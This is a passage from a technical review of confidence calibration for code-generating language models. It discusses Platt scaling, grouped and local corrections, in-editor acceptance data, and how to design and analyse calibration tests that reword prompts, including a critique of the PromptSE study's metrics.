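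The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Averaged token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.62 for Rathnasuriya and Yang's models on MBPP+, and confidence scores with AUROCs in that range also had almost no skill after correction in the earlier study. The newer study also seems not to have included sequence probability uncorrected for length.

The need for labelled programs may be the main obstacle to correction for a small team. Spiess and colleagues drew samples of various sizes from their data, fitted a curve to each, and tested it on the remaining programs, repeating this 500 times. It could take more than 64 labelled programs before skill became positive and ECE improved, and results kept improving as the sample grew into the hundreds.

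### Using a correction on another task

Spiess and colleagues found that a curve fitted on one task can work on a similar one, which would save a lot of labelling. They fitted a curve to GPT-3.5's normalised self-judged probability on HumanEval and applied it to MBPP, then did the reverse. The average skill score fell only from 0.14 to 0.12.

A correction fitted on single lines made calibration much worse on whole functions. When a curve fitted to sequence probability on line completion was applied to the two function benchmarks, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. GPT-3.5 solved about 68% of the functions on average, so if the corrected scores were too low throughout, they averaged only about 14%.

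Length probably explains most of this. A sequence probability of one in a million is a bad sign for a single line, but ordinary for a function of a hundred tokens. The pass rates also differed, at 33% for lines and 65 to 72% for functions. The two experiments used different scores, so they don't show how much the same change would have affected self-judged probability. Spiess and colleagues did see signs that this score holds up better. Rewording a task could also invalidate a correction, but that needs to be tested separately.

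### Separate corrections for similar programs

A single curve can be accurate on average but wrong for identifiable kinds of programs. Lin and colleagues therefore developed local Platt scaling for code revision. They converted each revision's input and output into a list of numbers representing its content, added the raw confidence score to the list, and grouped similar revisions into clusters with a minimum size of 50 to 150. They then fitted a separate Platt curve to each cluster. To correct a new revision's score, they used the curve from its nearest neighbour's cluster. If the revision fitted no cluster, they used either the shared curve or the raw score.

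The gains were small for program repair, where a shared curve already worked fairly well. With the lowest token probability as the score and exact match as the label, the shared curve had an ECE of 0.04 to 0.07 across the 14 models, and local curves lowered it to 0.02 to 0.05. Lin and colleagues tried many cluster settings and reported the ones that scored best on their calibration measures. If they calculated those measures on the test data, an improvement of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily come from the choice of settings.

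The gains were larger for revisions that act on a reviewer's comment. When any edit that brought the code closer to the reference counted as correct, ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.10 for CodeLlama-7B and from 0.24 to 0.08 for DeepSeek-LLM-67B. Two of the 14 models didn't improve.

Lin and colleagues attribute the larger gains to errors that vary more from one revision to another. The figures also suggest a simpler problem, that the training and test data had very different pass rates. CodeLlama-70B matched the reference in 51.8% of the test cases. After correction with a shared curve, its averaged token probabilities had an ECE of 0.31 and a Brier score of 0.33 to 0.34. The Brier score would have been about the same if every score had been 0.31 below that pass rate (0.518 × 0.482 + 0.31², or about 0.35). A Platt curve always matches the average pass rate of the data it was fitted on, so it would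 produce an error like this if the test data had a very different pass rate. The training examples came from a large, noisy collection that a language model had filtered, while the test examples had been selected by hand and then rewritten. This looks like another case where a correction failed to transfer to new data, and the local curves partly fixed it.

The study may also be unfair to averaged scores. Its fitting method penalises steep slopes, but averages vary so little that they need a steep slope, like the 27.3 in the example above. After correction with a shared curve, averages often fell into a single bucket, even for reviewers' comments, where they ranked revisions better than the lowest token probability did. Lin and colleagues mention this conflict with the penalty. Stretching the scores to a standard range before fitting would largely avoid it.

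After correction, token probabilities again predicted matching text better than they predicted a successful fix. Lin and colleagues don't report skill scores, but calculating them from the reported Brier scores and success rates gives about 0.06 to 0.32 for the lowest token probability on program repair, judged by exact match. On security fixes, judged by whether a static analysis tool still raised an alarm, the same calculation gives −0.05 to 0.05 with a shared curve and 0 to 0.07 with local curves.

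### Corrections based on language, length and difficulty

Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, grouped programs by known properties instead of letting an algorithm find clusters. The properties were programming language, code length, and complexity or the benchmark's difficulty labels. Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every group at once, including groups that overlap, such as Rust programs and long programs.

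They generated ten programs per problem with three open models, 171,420 in total. The raw score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole output, including any reasoning. The simplest grouped method adds a fixed amount to the score for each group a program belongs to. A more elaborate method, iterative grouped linear binning (IGLB), finds the group and score range with the largest error, fits a curve there, and repeats until the Brier score on separate validation data stops improving. The table gives skill scores.

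| Model and benchmark | Raw | Platt scaling | Fixed amount per group | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | −0.54 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS, LiveCodeBench | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Coder, MultiPL-E | −0.35 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS, MultiPL-E | −2.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, MultiPL-E | −1.63 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-Coder, McEval | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
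| GPT-OSS, McEval | −0.23 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, McEval | −0.67 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Both grouped methods beat Platt scaling in every row. MultiPL-E is HumanEval translated into 18 languages and McEval covers 40, so a model's pass rate can vary greatly within one benchmark, but Platt scaling fits one shared curve. For Qwen3-Coder on McEval's Rust problems, the average squared gap between score and pass rate after Platt scaling was 0.25, equivalent to being wrong by 0.5. IGLB reduced this average to 0.036. When Campos and colleagues tried the three kinds of group separately on McEval, language helped most and complexity least.

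The skill score of 0.76 for GPT-OSS is much less impressive than it looks. On LiveCodeBench, the model failed mainly by producing no usable code, and 90.8% of the programs it did produce were correct. About half of all its outputs seem to have passed, judging by the accuracy of the uncorrected scores. If so, checking only whether an output contained any code would give a skill score of about 0.8. Sorting outputs by code length would identify the empty ones.

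Qwen3-Coder's result is more robust. Its skill score with IGLB was still 0.42 after excluding outputs that contained no code. On the same remaining outputs, histogram binning gave a skill score of 0.28 when the confidence score covered the whole output, 0.12 when it covered only the code, and 0.05 when it covered only the last 40 tokens. The text around a program therefore seems to contain useful information. However, ECE was lower, and so better, for the code alone (0.014) than for the whole output (0.050).

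Group-wise correction can improve the ranking because it uses more than the raw score. Two programs with the same token probabilities get different corrected scores if one is in Python and the other in Rust. But the comparison doesn't include a method that uses the groups without token probabilities, so we can't tell how much of the skill comes from the model's confidence and how much from knowing which problems are hard. Developers also won't have difficulty labels for their own tasks, though they will know the language and the length.

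Iterative grouped histogram binning, which shifts the scores in one group and bucket at a time, did badly for GPT-OSS on MultiPL-E, with a skill score of −1.86 compared with −2.07 for the raw scores. It seems to have corrected too little here, although Campos and colleagues describe it as prone to overfitting. Its stopping rule allows an average squared gap of 0.1 in a group that holds half the programs, so scores there can still be wrong by about 0.3.

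### Showing the model similar programs

For line completion, Spiess and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to GPT-3.5's normalised self-judged probability when the prompt included five earlier completions with known test results. This result is useful for comparison, but it doesn't show the effect of correcting a token-probability score. The best examples were found by searching for similar prompts with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query.

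With similar examples retrieved, Platt scaling raised the skill score from 0.08 to 0.15, with an ECE of 0.02. With random examples or none, the corrected skill score was zero. GPT-3.5's token-probability scores reached a skill of 0.07 and 0.08 on the same task after correction, so the retrieved examples roughly doubled the skill.

On whole functions, similar examples had no clear advantage over random ones after correction. The skill scores were 0.18 with similar examples and 0.16 with random ones on HumanEval, and 0.14 and 0.16 on MBPP. Line completions came from 50 real projects, and a search for similar prompts would often find code from the same project. Similar examples may have helped there because they showed how the model had done on that project. If so, a team would need test results from its own code to get the same benefit.

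### Calibration inside an editor

All these results come from benchmarks or collected code. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested Platt scaling on developers' responses to code suggestions in JetBrains' programming editors. The study covered 24.8 million suggestions in Java, Python and Kotlin, shown on about 760,000 devices in the first half of 2025. The suggestions came from Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter model, and the raw score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A suggestion counted as a success if the developer accepted it, which happened 26% of the time. Acceptance differs from passing tests, since a developer may reject working code or accept code that needs fixing.

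The researchers fitted the curve on about 20,000 examples from a separate dataset and applied it to the editor logs. ECE fell from 0.301 to 0.092. The skill score rose from −0.558 to −0.015, which means the corrected score was still slightly worse than assuming a 26% chance for every suggestion. Fitting a separate curve for each language did not consistently improve the results.

That result doesn't show that token probabilities hold no information about acceptance, because the curve was fitted to labels that measured how closely a suggestion resembled the original code, so it had to transfer to a new label as well as to new data. In a fairer test, Koohestani and colleagues gave each developer a personal curve, updated it as that person accepted or dismissed suggestions, and always tested it on later ones. The average ECE fell to 0.066, but the skill score was still only 0.020, ranging from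 0.009 for the least active users to 0.024 for the most active. Separate curves for each project did worse when there was little data, with a skill score of −0.040 for the least active combinations of user and project.

The same researchers studied how an editor should present such a score. They held design sessions with three professional designers, interviewed five developers, and showed two mock-ups to 153 more developers. Both mock-ups marked doubtful code in yellow, one in automatic completions and the other in code that the developer had requested. Each got a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5. When asked to choose, 76 developers preferred the signal in requested code, 55 preferred it in automatic completions, and 17 wanted neither. The other five presumably didn't answer.

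Koohestani and colleagues conclude that developers prefer colours to numbers. Their evidence comes from the interviews, because neither mock-up in the survey showed a number. The five interviewees wanted an explanation more than a score, and all wanted to set the threshold themselves. Colours still depend on applying a threshold to the score, so the score has to be reliable even if the developer never sees it.

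## Designing a test with reworded prompts

A developer who has fitted a confidence correction on one set of prompts needs to know whether it still works when colleagues ask for the same programs in other words. A researcher can test this by rewording benchmark problems that come with tests, then comparing the model's confidence and pass rates before and after. Each reworded prompt must ask for the same program, with the function signature and tests unchanged. Researchers have written many such prompts for code models, but mostly to study pass rates. A calibration test can reuse these prompts, but it needs measurements beyond pass rates.

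### Kinds of rewording

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first broad benchmark of this kind. It alters task descriptions in ten ways, including typos, synonyms, changes of tense and back-translation, in which software translates the text into another language and back. In one MBPP problem, back-translation changes "all words which are at least 4 characters long in a string" to "all words in a string at least 4 characters long". Most of the changes are random, so the benchmark has five versions of each kind.

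CodeGen-16B solved 30.5% of the original HumanEval problems, but 12.8% when a problem counted as solved only if the model solved every reworded version, up to 50 prompts per problem. A second measure counts changes in either direction. Together, the two measures imply that about 29 of the 164 problems went from solved to failed under at least one rewording, and that about 29 went from failed to solved.

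ReCode also reformats half-written functions, for example by adding blank lines or turning the description into comments. By the same strict count, reformatting lowered CodeGen-16B's pass rate on these functions from 54.9% to 35.4%. Other changes rename the function, so a test with a fixed signature has to leave them out.

To select realistic changes to prompts, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed 52 programmers and researchers who had used models to write code. *NLPerturbator* uses the 18 kinds of change, out of 25, that most respondents considered realistic, plus three combinations. Each of six open models then wrote 15 programs per prompt. The table gives the models' average pass@1 in per cent.

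| Change | Example | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Print even numbers from a list of numbers" | 31.8 | 47.1 |
| Keyboard typo | "Writr a function" | 30.1 | 45.7 |
| Synonym | "locate" for "find" | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| Paraphrase | "Given a list of numbers, print the even numbers" | 30.0 | 46.4 |
| Question | "Can you print even numbers from a list of numbers?" | 30.3 | 44.2 |
| Average of all 21 | | 30.9 | 46.2 |

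The synonym figures are averages of the six models' results, because the averages printed in the paper, 18.3 and 27.7, don't match those results. The abstract gives an average drop of 4.8% to 6.1%, but these are relative drops for questions alone. Across all the changes, pass@1 fell by 0.9 percentage points.

Most of the gap between ReCode's 18-point drop and NLPerturbator's 1-point drop probably comes from how the two studies score results. ReCode requires success on every version of a prompt, while the NLPerturbator figures are averages. The studies also tested different models, and Chen and colleagues corrected the NLPerturbator prompts by hand.

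Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026), in *Code Roulette*, measured how much the code itself changed. They gave four chat models prompts with increasing amounts of typos, synonyms or paraphrasing, and compared the syntax trees of the resulting programs on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). With heavy typos, similarity fell to about 0.3. With synonyms, similarity dropped quickly at first and then levelled off, ending just below 0.5 for two of the models and staying above 0.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They did not run the programs, so a low similarity may only mean the model wrote a different correct solution.

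The effect of rewording a prompt seems to depend on whether the change alters words or whole sentences. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* that changes to words hurt code models most and changes to whole sentences least. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Brittlebench* on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points under the worst word-level change, such as typos or odd spacing, and 0.4 points under the worst paraphrase. GPT-5 lost 9.3 and 5.7 points, respectively.

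But GPT-4o wrote those paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's paraphrase may be easier for other models because it standardises the language. A test that relies on model-written paraphrases could therefore understate the effect of real users' wording. Including some human-written versions would help, as would varying the tone, which PromptSE does with templates for emotions and personalities.

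### Checking that the task is the same

Automatic rewording often changes the task. In ReCode's synonym version of the problem above, the task is to find words "which equal at least 4 character long in a chain". NLPerturbator's software replaced "odd", in a task about odd numbers, with "queer". The two authors who reviewed its synonym prompts for HumanEval judged only 21% of them natural, and about half of its paraphrases barely differed from the originals. The authors read every prompt and rewrote the bad ones.

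Someone has to read the reworded prompts, because test results alone don't show whether a failure comes from the model or from a prompt that has lost part of the task. In one of their examples, the task was to count the distinct characters in a string "regardless of case". StarCoder solved it, but when the prompt accidentally repeated the word "it", the model wrote a program that treated upper and lower case as different. A prompt that left out "regardless of case" could easily produce the same faulty program, but that would be the prompt's fault.

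Missing requirements can have a much larger effect than a change of wording. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) cites an experiment in which ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete descriptions lowered pass@1 by 20 to 40%. A few such prompts among the reworded ones could account for all of a one-point drop.

Rewording should leave the signature and the examples in the prompt unchanged. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examined 52 cases in which a changed prompt led a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to correct a wrong program. In seven of them, a new function name caused the correction by leading the model to take a different approach. ReCode also protects function, variable and type names in the description, so that it doesn't replace the word "list" in a request for a list.

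For the rest of the text, the test can use Romanou and colleagues' rule that a rewording keeps the meaning if it doesn't change the expected answer or remove information needed to find it. For code, the rule should also exclude rewordings that add information, because a paraphrase that settles an ambiguity in the original makes the task easier. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 100 prompts for each combination of benchmark and change, and had three experts label 35 prompts for each of the riskiest changes. The prompts kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

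Similarity scores are a poor substitute for this kind of review. In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) extended ReCode to Java, C++ and JavaScript and measured how similar each altered description was to the original. Synonym substitution scored 0.88 and typos scored 0.86 to 0.87. The scores are close even though replacing "string" with "chain" may change the task, while misspelling "least" as "leasy" does not.

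Reviewers also disagree about which rewordings preserve a prompt's meaning. Two people rated 300 of Rabbi and colleagues' prompt pairs for similarity of meaning, and the average was about 0.95 out of 1. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.06 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the ratings are high, but these values still mean that the two raters seldom picked out the same prompts as doubtful. In ReCode's review, most of the five raters judged the meaning fully preserved in 90% of pairs. If that rate holds for the descriptions, about five of the 50 prompts for each problem are questionable, and some of the fall to 12.8% may come from rewordings that changed the task.

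Before seeing the results, reviewers should discard any reworded prompt that adds or drops a requirement. If they see the results first, they may look harder for faults in the prompts that produced failures.

### Rescoring a program or generating a new one

Rewording a prompt can change the model's confidence score for the same program or lead the model to write a different program. Scoring the same program under each wording isolates the first effect.

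Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, turned this idea into an index of sensitivity. For N wordings x_1, …, x_N of one request, with y_j the response to x_j and L_j its length in tokens, the index is

ψ = 1/(N(N−1)) × Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) |ln( P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j) )|.

Each term is the absolute change in the log of the geometric mean token probability when x_i replaces x_j. A value of 0.05 means that the geometric mean typically changes by about 5%. On open-ended instructions, the value for the chat version of Llama 3 8B was 0.41 for paraphrases and 0.15 for template changes. On multiple-choice questions, template changes had the larger effect, at 1.05 compared with 0.13 for paraphrases. Chatterjee and colleagues did not test code.

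A calibration study should drop the absolute value, since it matters whether confidence rises or falls. It should keep the other feature of the index, which is that every response is scored under every wording. Suppose the model samples a program y under wording A, at temperature 1. The average of

ln P(y | A) − ln P(y | B)

over such programs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative. Programs written under A are thus less likely under B on average, even if B is just as good a wording. A researcher who rescored in only one direction could mistake this for a loss of confidence caused by the new wording.

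Generating a new program under each wording measures what a user would experience, because users don't rescore old code. The two designs can give quite different results. In this hypothetical example, each figure is an average of mean token probabilities.

| | Scored under wording A | Scored under wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written under A | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Programs written under B | 0.90 | 0.94 |

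When the model generates new programs from the reworded prompt, confidence falls by 0.01, from 0.95 to 0.94. The table shows a fall of 0.04 when the old programs are rescored under the new wording, then a rise of 0.03 when the model switches to programs it scores higher under that wording. The user would see almost no change in confidence, although the probabilities of each fixed program changed noticeably. Only the new programs need testing, since rescoring the old ones doesn't change their code or test results.

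Every token probability is worth saving, not just the final score. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) points out that a change in pass rate can't show whether a failure began with a local spike in uncertainty or a gradual drift.

Verbalized confidence depends on two prompts, one requesting an answer and one requesting a confidence figure. Xia and colleagues reworded them separately in tests on tasks other than code. The stated confidence was more stable when they reworded only the answer request (0.986 on their robustness measure) than when they reworded only the confidence request (0.913). A researcher studying the wording of the task should keep the confidence request fixed.

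### What a change in ECE consists of

ECE often rises after rewording simply because the model solves fewer problems. If the mean score is above the pass rate in every bucket, the gap that ECE averages is simply the mean score minus the pass rate. The weighted sum of the bucket means is the overall mean score, and the weighted sum of the bucket pass rates is the overall pass rate. Therefore

ECE = mean confidence − pass rate,

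and, if the condition holds for both wordings,

change in ECE = change in mean confidence − change in pass rate.

Suppose rewording lowers mean confidence from 0.95 to 0.94 and the pass rate from 0.70 to 0.60. ECE rises from 0.25 to 0.34. The lower pass rate adds 0.10 and the lower confidence subtracts 0.01, so the whole increase comes from the drop in correctness. It would be misleading to say that the rewording made the model more confident, because its confidence fell by 0.01, though it would have had to fall by 0.10 to keep ECE the same.

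Rescoring can't change the pass rate, so the change in ECE equals the change in mean confidence. In the table above, rescoring the programs written under A would lower ECE by 0.04. This apparent improvement in calibration would occur only because mean confidence started above the pass rate, so lowering it brings the two closer.

Mean token probability is far too high for most models, so it usually exceeds the pass rate in every bucket, and ECE equals mean confidence minus pass rate. Sequence probability is often close to zero for whole functions, so ECE is instead the pass rate minus mean confidence. If sequence probability stays at 0.02 while a rewording lowers the pass rate from 0.70 to 0.60, ECE improves from 0.68 to 0.58. The same rewording would then make mean token probability look worse calibrated and sequence probability look better calibrated. When some buckets are overconfident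 and others underconfident, as is common after correction, ECE is larger than the difference between mean confidence and pass rate. Reporting both averages beside ECE for each wording avoids most of this confusion.

### Testing an old correction on new wording

To test whether a correction carries over, a researcher can split the problems into two halves, with all the wordings of a problem in the same half, and then take four steps:

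1. Fit a Platt curve to the original prompts in the first half.
2. Apply it to the original prompts in the second half, as a baseline.
3. Apply the same curve, unchanged, to the reworded prompts in the second half.
4. Fit a new curve to the reworded prompts in the first half, and apply that to the reworded prompts in the second.

The gap between steps 2 and 3 is what a developer would lose by keeping the old curve. Some of that loss may come from scores that have become less informative, which no curve can repair. Refitting the curve would recover the gap between steps 3 and 4. Kim and Kang made this second comparison for short factual answers and found that corrections fitted under one prompt did worse under another.

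Small shifts in raw scores matter more here than they do for raw ECE. In the earlier worked example, the fitted curve had a slope of 27.3 and corrected a raw score of 0.95 to 0.745. It would correct 0.94 to 0.686. If rewording lowers the raw score by that 0.01 but the program is unchanged and equally likely to be right, the corrected score becomes about 0.06 too low. A developer with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the program under one wording and review it under the other. If the pass rate has instead fallen by 0.10, the corrected score drops by more than half that amount, while the raw score drops by only 0.01.

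Testing a threshold is simpler. The researcher chooses it using the original prompts in the first half, then counts how many programs clear it under each wording in the second half and how many of those pass. Both counts are necessary because a wording that lowers every score could leave the pass rate among accepted programs unchanged while leaving the developer to review nearly every program.

A correction that gives nearly every program the overall pass rate will seem to carry over well to reworded prompts. The Platt curve that Rathnasuriya and Yang fitted to CodeLlama's mean token probabilities on MBPP+ had almost no skill. Such a curve gives nearly every program a score of about 0.46, the pass rate, and will do the same under any similar wording. Its ECE on reworded prompts would be roughly the change in the pass rate. If that change is only a point or two, as in the NLPerturbator averages,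 ECE stays low even though the score contains almost no information about which programs are correct. Checking whether the skill score holds up under rewording is therefore informative only if it is positive under the original wording.

### Separating wording from sampling noise

A model may write different programs for the same prompt, so a changed result after rewording may not be caused by the rewording. Paleyes and colleagues controlled for this by sending each unchanged prompt five times. Even at temperature zero, the programs for their own open-ended tasks had an average similarity of only 0.7. If the similarity after rewording were 0.6, the drop from that baseline would be 0.1, rather than the 0.4 found by assuming a baseline of 1.

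The same control works for test results. Let q_A and q_B be the chances that a program for one problem passes under wordings A and B. Two programs written under the same wording have different outcomes with probability 2q(1 − q). For programs written under different wordings, the probability is

q_A(1 − q_B) + q_B(1 − q_A).

Subtracting the average of the two same-wording disagreement rates from the different-wording rate leaves exactly (q_A − q_B)². If q_A is 0.9 and q_B is 0.7, programs from different wordings disagree 34% of the time, while programs from the same wording disagree 30% of the time on average. The remaining 0.04 is the square of the true difference, 0.2. Averaged over many problems, this quantity also includes effects that cancel out in the pass rate, such as ReCode's 29 losses and 29 gains.

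Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they could not make this subtraction. They therefore describe their estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound. For some models, that estimate reaches half of the variance in correctness.

Fixing the random seed doesn't remove sampling noise. *Dating the Model* (2026) varied the date given in the prompt, on HumanEval among other benchmarks. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical output, so the paper concludes that all the variation came from the date. But the models sampled at their default temperatures, with one seed. A tiny shift in probability can change one sampled token and everything after it, and another seed might have turned a loss into a gain. Identical reruns show that an experiment is reproducible, but to measure sampling noise, a researcher has to generate several programs per wording with different seeds.

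Sampling more programs per problem also makes smaller effects detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest gap between two models' HumanEval scores that would be statistically significant. With one program per problem and no pairing, the gap has to be about 11 percentage points. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8, and also averaging over many programs per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. One model under two wordings may behave more consistently than two different models, so the required gap could be smaller still. HumanEval alone could probably still not confirm a one-point drop for a single model.

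Intervals for the changes in mean confidence, pass rate, ECE and skill score should come from paired resampling by problem, which keeps all the wordings and programs for a problem together. Treating ten wordings of 164 problems as 1,640 independent problems would make the intervals up to about three times too narrow.

### The average and the worst wording

An average over wordings can hide one that works badly, so a study should also report the worst result. That result depends heavily on how the study defines "worst". Rabbi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on JavaScript problems with altered descriptions. The pass rate was 60% with the original prompts, 53% when the model had to solve at least three of five altered versions, and 35% when it had to solve all five.

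Sampling noise alone could produce much of that pattern. Rabbi and colleagues generated one program per altered prompt at a temperature of 0.2, and some of the five prompts were identical. A model that passes a problem 90% of the time will pass at least three of five attempts 99% of the time, but all five only 59% of the time. The strict count also falls as the number of versions grows. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by testing one to ten versions, and they recommend five as a compromise between computation and coverage.

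Testing calibration on only the worst version of each problem would be a mistake, because this selects programs because they failed and would make almost any score look overconfident. A search that stops at the first failure has the same problem. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) sort the reworded prompts by their distance from the original and test them in that order until the new code behaves differently. This efficiently measures how much a prompt can be reworded before the code's behavior changes, and they found that the amount is smaller for complex tasks and advanced topics such as multi-threading. But the prompts tested this way are not a fair sample for estimating a pass rate or an ECE.

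A sounder choice is to apply each kind of rewording to the whole benchmark, calculate ECE and the skill score for each, and report the worst and average results. The worst result will still tend to look worse than it really is, because of chance. If sampling noise gives each pass rate on HumanEval a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the lowest pass rate among five equally good wordings will be about 3 points below their true rate on average. The researcher can remove this bias by using half the problems to identify the worst wording and the other half to measure it.

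## What happens to code models' confidence when prompts are reworded

Only one published study appears to have measured code models' calibration before and after rewording prompts. Many others reword programming tasks and count the programs that pass, and several measure calibration on fixed prompts. In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) used their PromptSE framework to calculate expected calibration error (ECE) for code models under prompts written in different moods. They found that rewording changes how often programs pass, but their results are little help in judging whether confidence changes to match, because the confidence scores used to calculate ECE seem to have been close to zero whatever the wording.

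### How PromptSE rewords and scores

Ma and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-Chat, reword the 164 problem descriptions in HumanEval using templates for emotions and personalities, so that the same request might come from a calm developer or a frustrated one. The function signature, types and imports stayed the same, and filters were meant to remove rewrites whose meaning had changed. Each problem got 30 rewrites at each of three strengths, labelled 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for a total of 14,760 prompts. Fourteen open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families then wrote 16 programs per prompt at a temperature of 0.2.

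The main measure, SoftExec, is a pass rate in which more probable programs count for more. If ℓ_i is the logarithm of program i's sequence probability, and r_i is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails, then

w_i = e^(ℓ_i) / (e^(ℓ_1) + … + e^(ℓ_16))

SoftExec = w_1 r_1 + … + w_16 r_16

Suppose 12 of the 16 programs pass, but each of the four failing programs is three times as probable as each passing one. The ordinary pass rate is 0.75, while SoftExec is 12 / (12 + 4 × 3) = 0.5.

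SoftExec can't show how confident a model is overall, because the weights always sum to 1. If a new wording made all 16 programs a thousand times less probable, neither the weights nor the score would change. More probable programs also count twice, since they appear more often among the 16 samples and then get larger weights.

To measure stability, Ma and colleagues take the absolute difference between a problem's SoftExec under the original prompt and under each rewrite, average these differences, and subtract the average from 1. They call the result elasticity. A value of 1 means that the score never moved. Averaging over all problems gives E(d) for each strength d, and a final formula combines the three strengths into a single figure, AUC-E:

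AUC-E = (E(0.1) + 4 E(0.2) + E(0.3)) / 9

For models that don't return token probabilities, a variant called PromptSELight uses ordinary pass rates instead.

### What happened to correctness

The average absolute change in pass rate was 0.078, 0.082 and 0.078 at the three strengths. Ma and colleagues also report the change in SoftExec for 13 of the 14 models. SoftExec fell at all three strengths for 12 of them and rose by about 0.02 for CodeLlama-34b. At the lightest strength, the median change was a drop of 0.045, but SoftExec fell by 0.307 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7b, 0.282 for Qwen-32b and 0.180 for Qwen-14b. These three models account for about two-thirds of the total drop.

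Stronger rewrites did not harm these three models more than lighter ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-7b lost 0.307 under the lightest rewrites and 0.214 under the heaviest. Ma and colleagues say that light rewording often preserves performance, which is true of most of the models but not of these three. The cause may be something common to all the rewrites. For instance, the models may have seen HumanEval's original text in training, or the rewriting may have dropped requirements. The losses are much larger than the average of 0.9 percentage points in NLPerturbator, whose authors corrected the reworded prompts by hand but also tested different models.

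Elasticity was between about 0.75 and 0.85 for most models, so a typical problem's score moved by 0.15 to 0.25. The average loss was smaller because gains and losses on individual problems partly cancel. CodeLlama-34b's average score rose by 0.02, but its score on a typical problem moved by about 0.17.

Some of this movement is sampling noise. If a model solves a problem half the time, the pass rates of two batches of 16 programs for the same prompt will differ by about 0.14 on average. The noise is smaller for problems that a model nearly always or nearly never solves. Elasticity does not correct for this noise, so a model can look sensitive to wording simply because it solves many problems only some of the time.

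### Why the stability scores mislead

Ma and colleagues report AUC-E values from about 0.40 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7b to 0.65 for Qwen-1.5b on a scale they describe as running from 0 to 1, but their formula can't produce a value above 0.667. Its three terms have weights of 1, 4 and 1, which add up to 6, but it divides by 9, so a model whose scores never changed would get 6/9. Treating the interval from 0.1 to 0.3 as 0.3 long instead of 0.2 would produce the 9. Dividing by 6 would give the intended scale, on which the models range from about 0.61 to 0.97. The error doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes a nearly perfect score of about 0.97 appear as 0.65.

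A more serious problem with the ranking is that a model that nearly always fails looks stable. Qwen-1.5b has the highest AUC-E in the study and apparently the lowest pass rate, 0.029. Rewording lowered its SoftExec by about 0.026, or around nine-tenths, yet its elasticity was 0.97. That is about the lowest elasticity possible for a model with average scores of 0.029 before rewording and 0.003 after. Even if it never solved the same problem under both wordings, its elasticity would be at least 1 − 0.032 = 0.968.

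This also weakens the paper's conclusion that performance and stability are largely decoupled. The rank correlation between pass rate and AUC-E was −0.43, with a 95% interval from −0.88 to 0.25. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a strong negative relationship, and a measure that favours weak models would tend to produce one.

PromptSELight is only a rough substitute for the full method. AUC-E scores from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.72 and differed by 0.040 on average, about a sixth of the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models.

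### What the ECE figures measure

Overall ECE ranged from 0.055 for Qwen-1.5b to 0.622 for DS-Coder-6.7b. Ma and colleagues never directly compare ECE under original and reworded prompts, but they print a heatmap of 1 − ECE for 13 models under eight moods and a ninth condition called "neutral", which seems to be the original prompts. The table gives these values as ECE, with the eight moods averaged, and also lists the change in SoftExec, averaged over the three strengths.

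| Model | ECE, neutral | ECE, eight moods | Change in ECE | Change in SoftExec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32b | 0.295 | 0.041 | −0.254 | −0.265 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7b | 0.818 | 0.583 | −0.235 | −0.256 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.476 | 0.355 | −0.121 | −0.156 |
| Llama-8b | 0.503 | 0.390 | −0.113 | −0.140 |
| DS-Coder-v2-Lite | 0.744 | 0.664 | −0.080 | −0.084 |
| CodeLlama-13b | 0.369 | 0.313 | −0.056 | −0.052 |
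| DS-Coder-6.7b | 0.718 | 0.667 | −0.051 | −0.060 |
| Qwen-7b | 0.337 | 0.289 | −0.048 | −0.041 |
| DS-Coder-33b | 0.675 | 0.635 | −0.040 | −0.035 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 0.355 | 0.318 | −0.037 | −0.035 |
| Qwen-1.5b | 0.029 | 0.015 | −0.014 | −0.026 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 0.614 | 0.608 | −0.006 | −0.016 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.000 | +0.020 |

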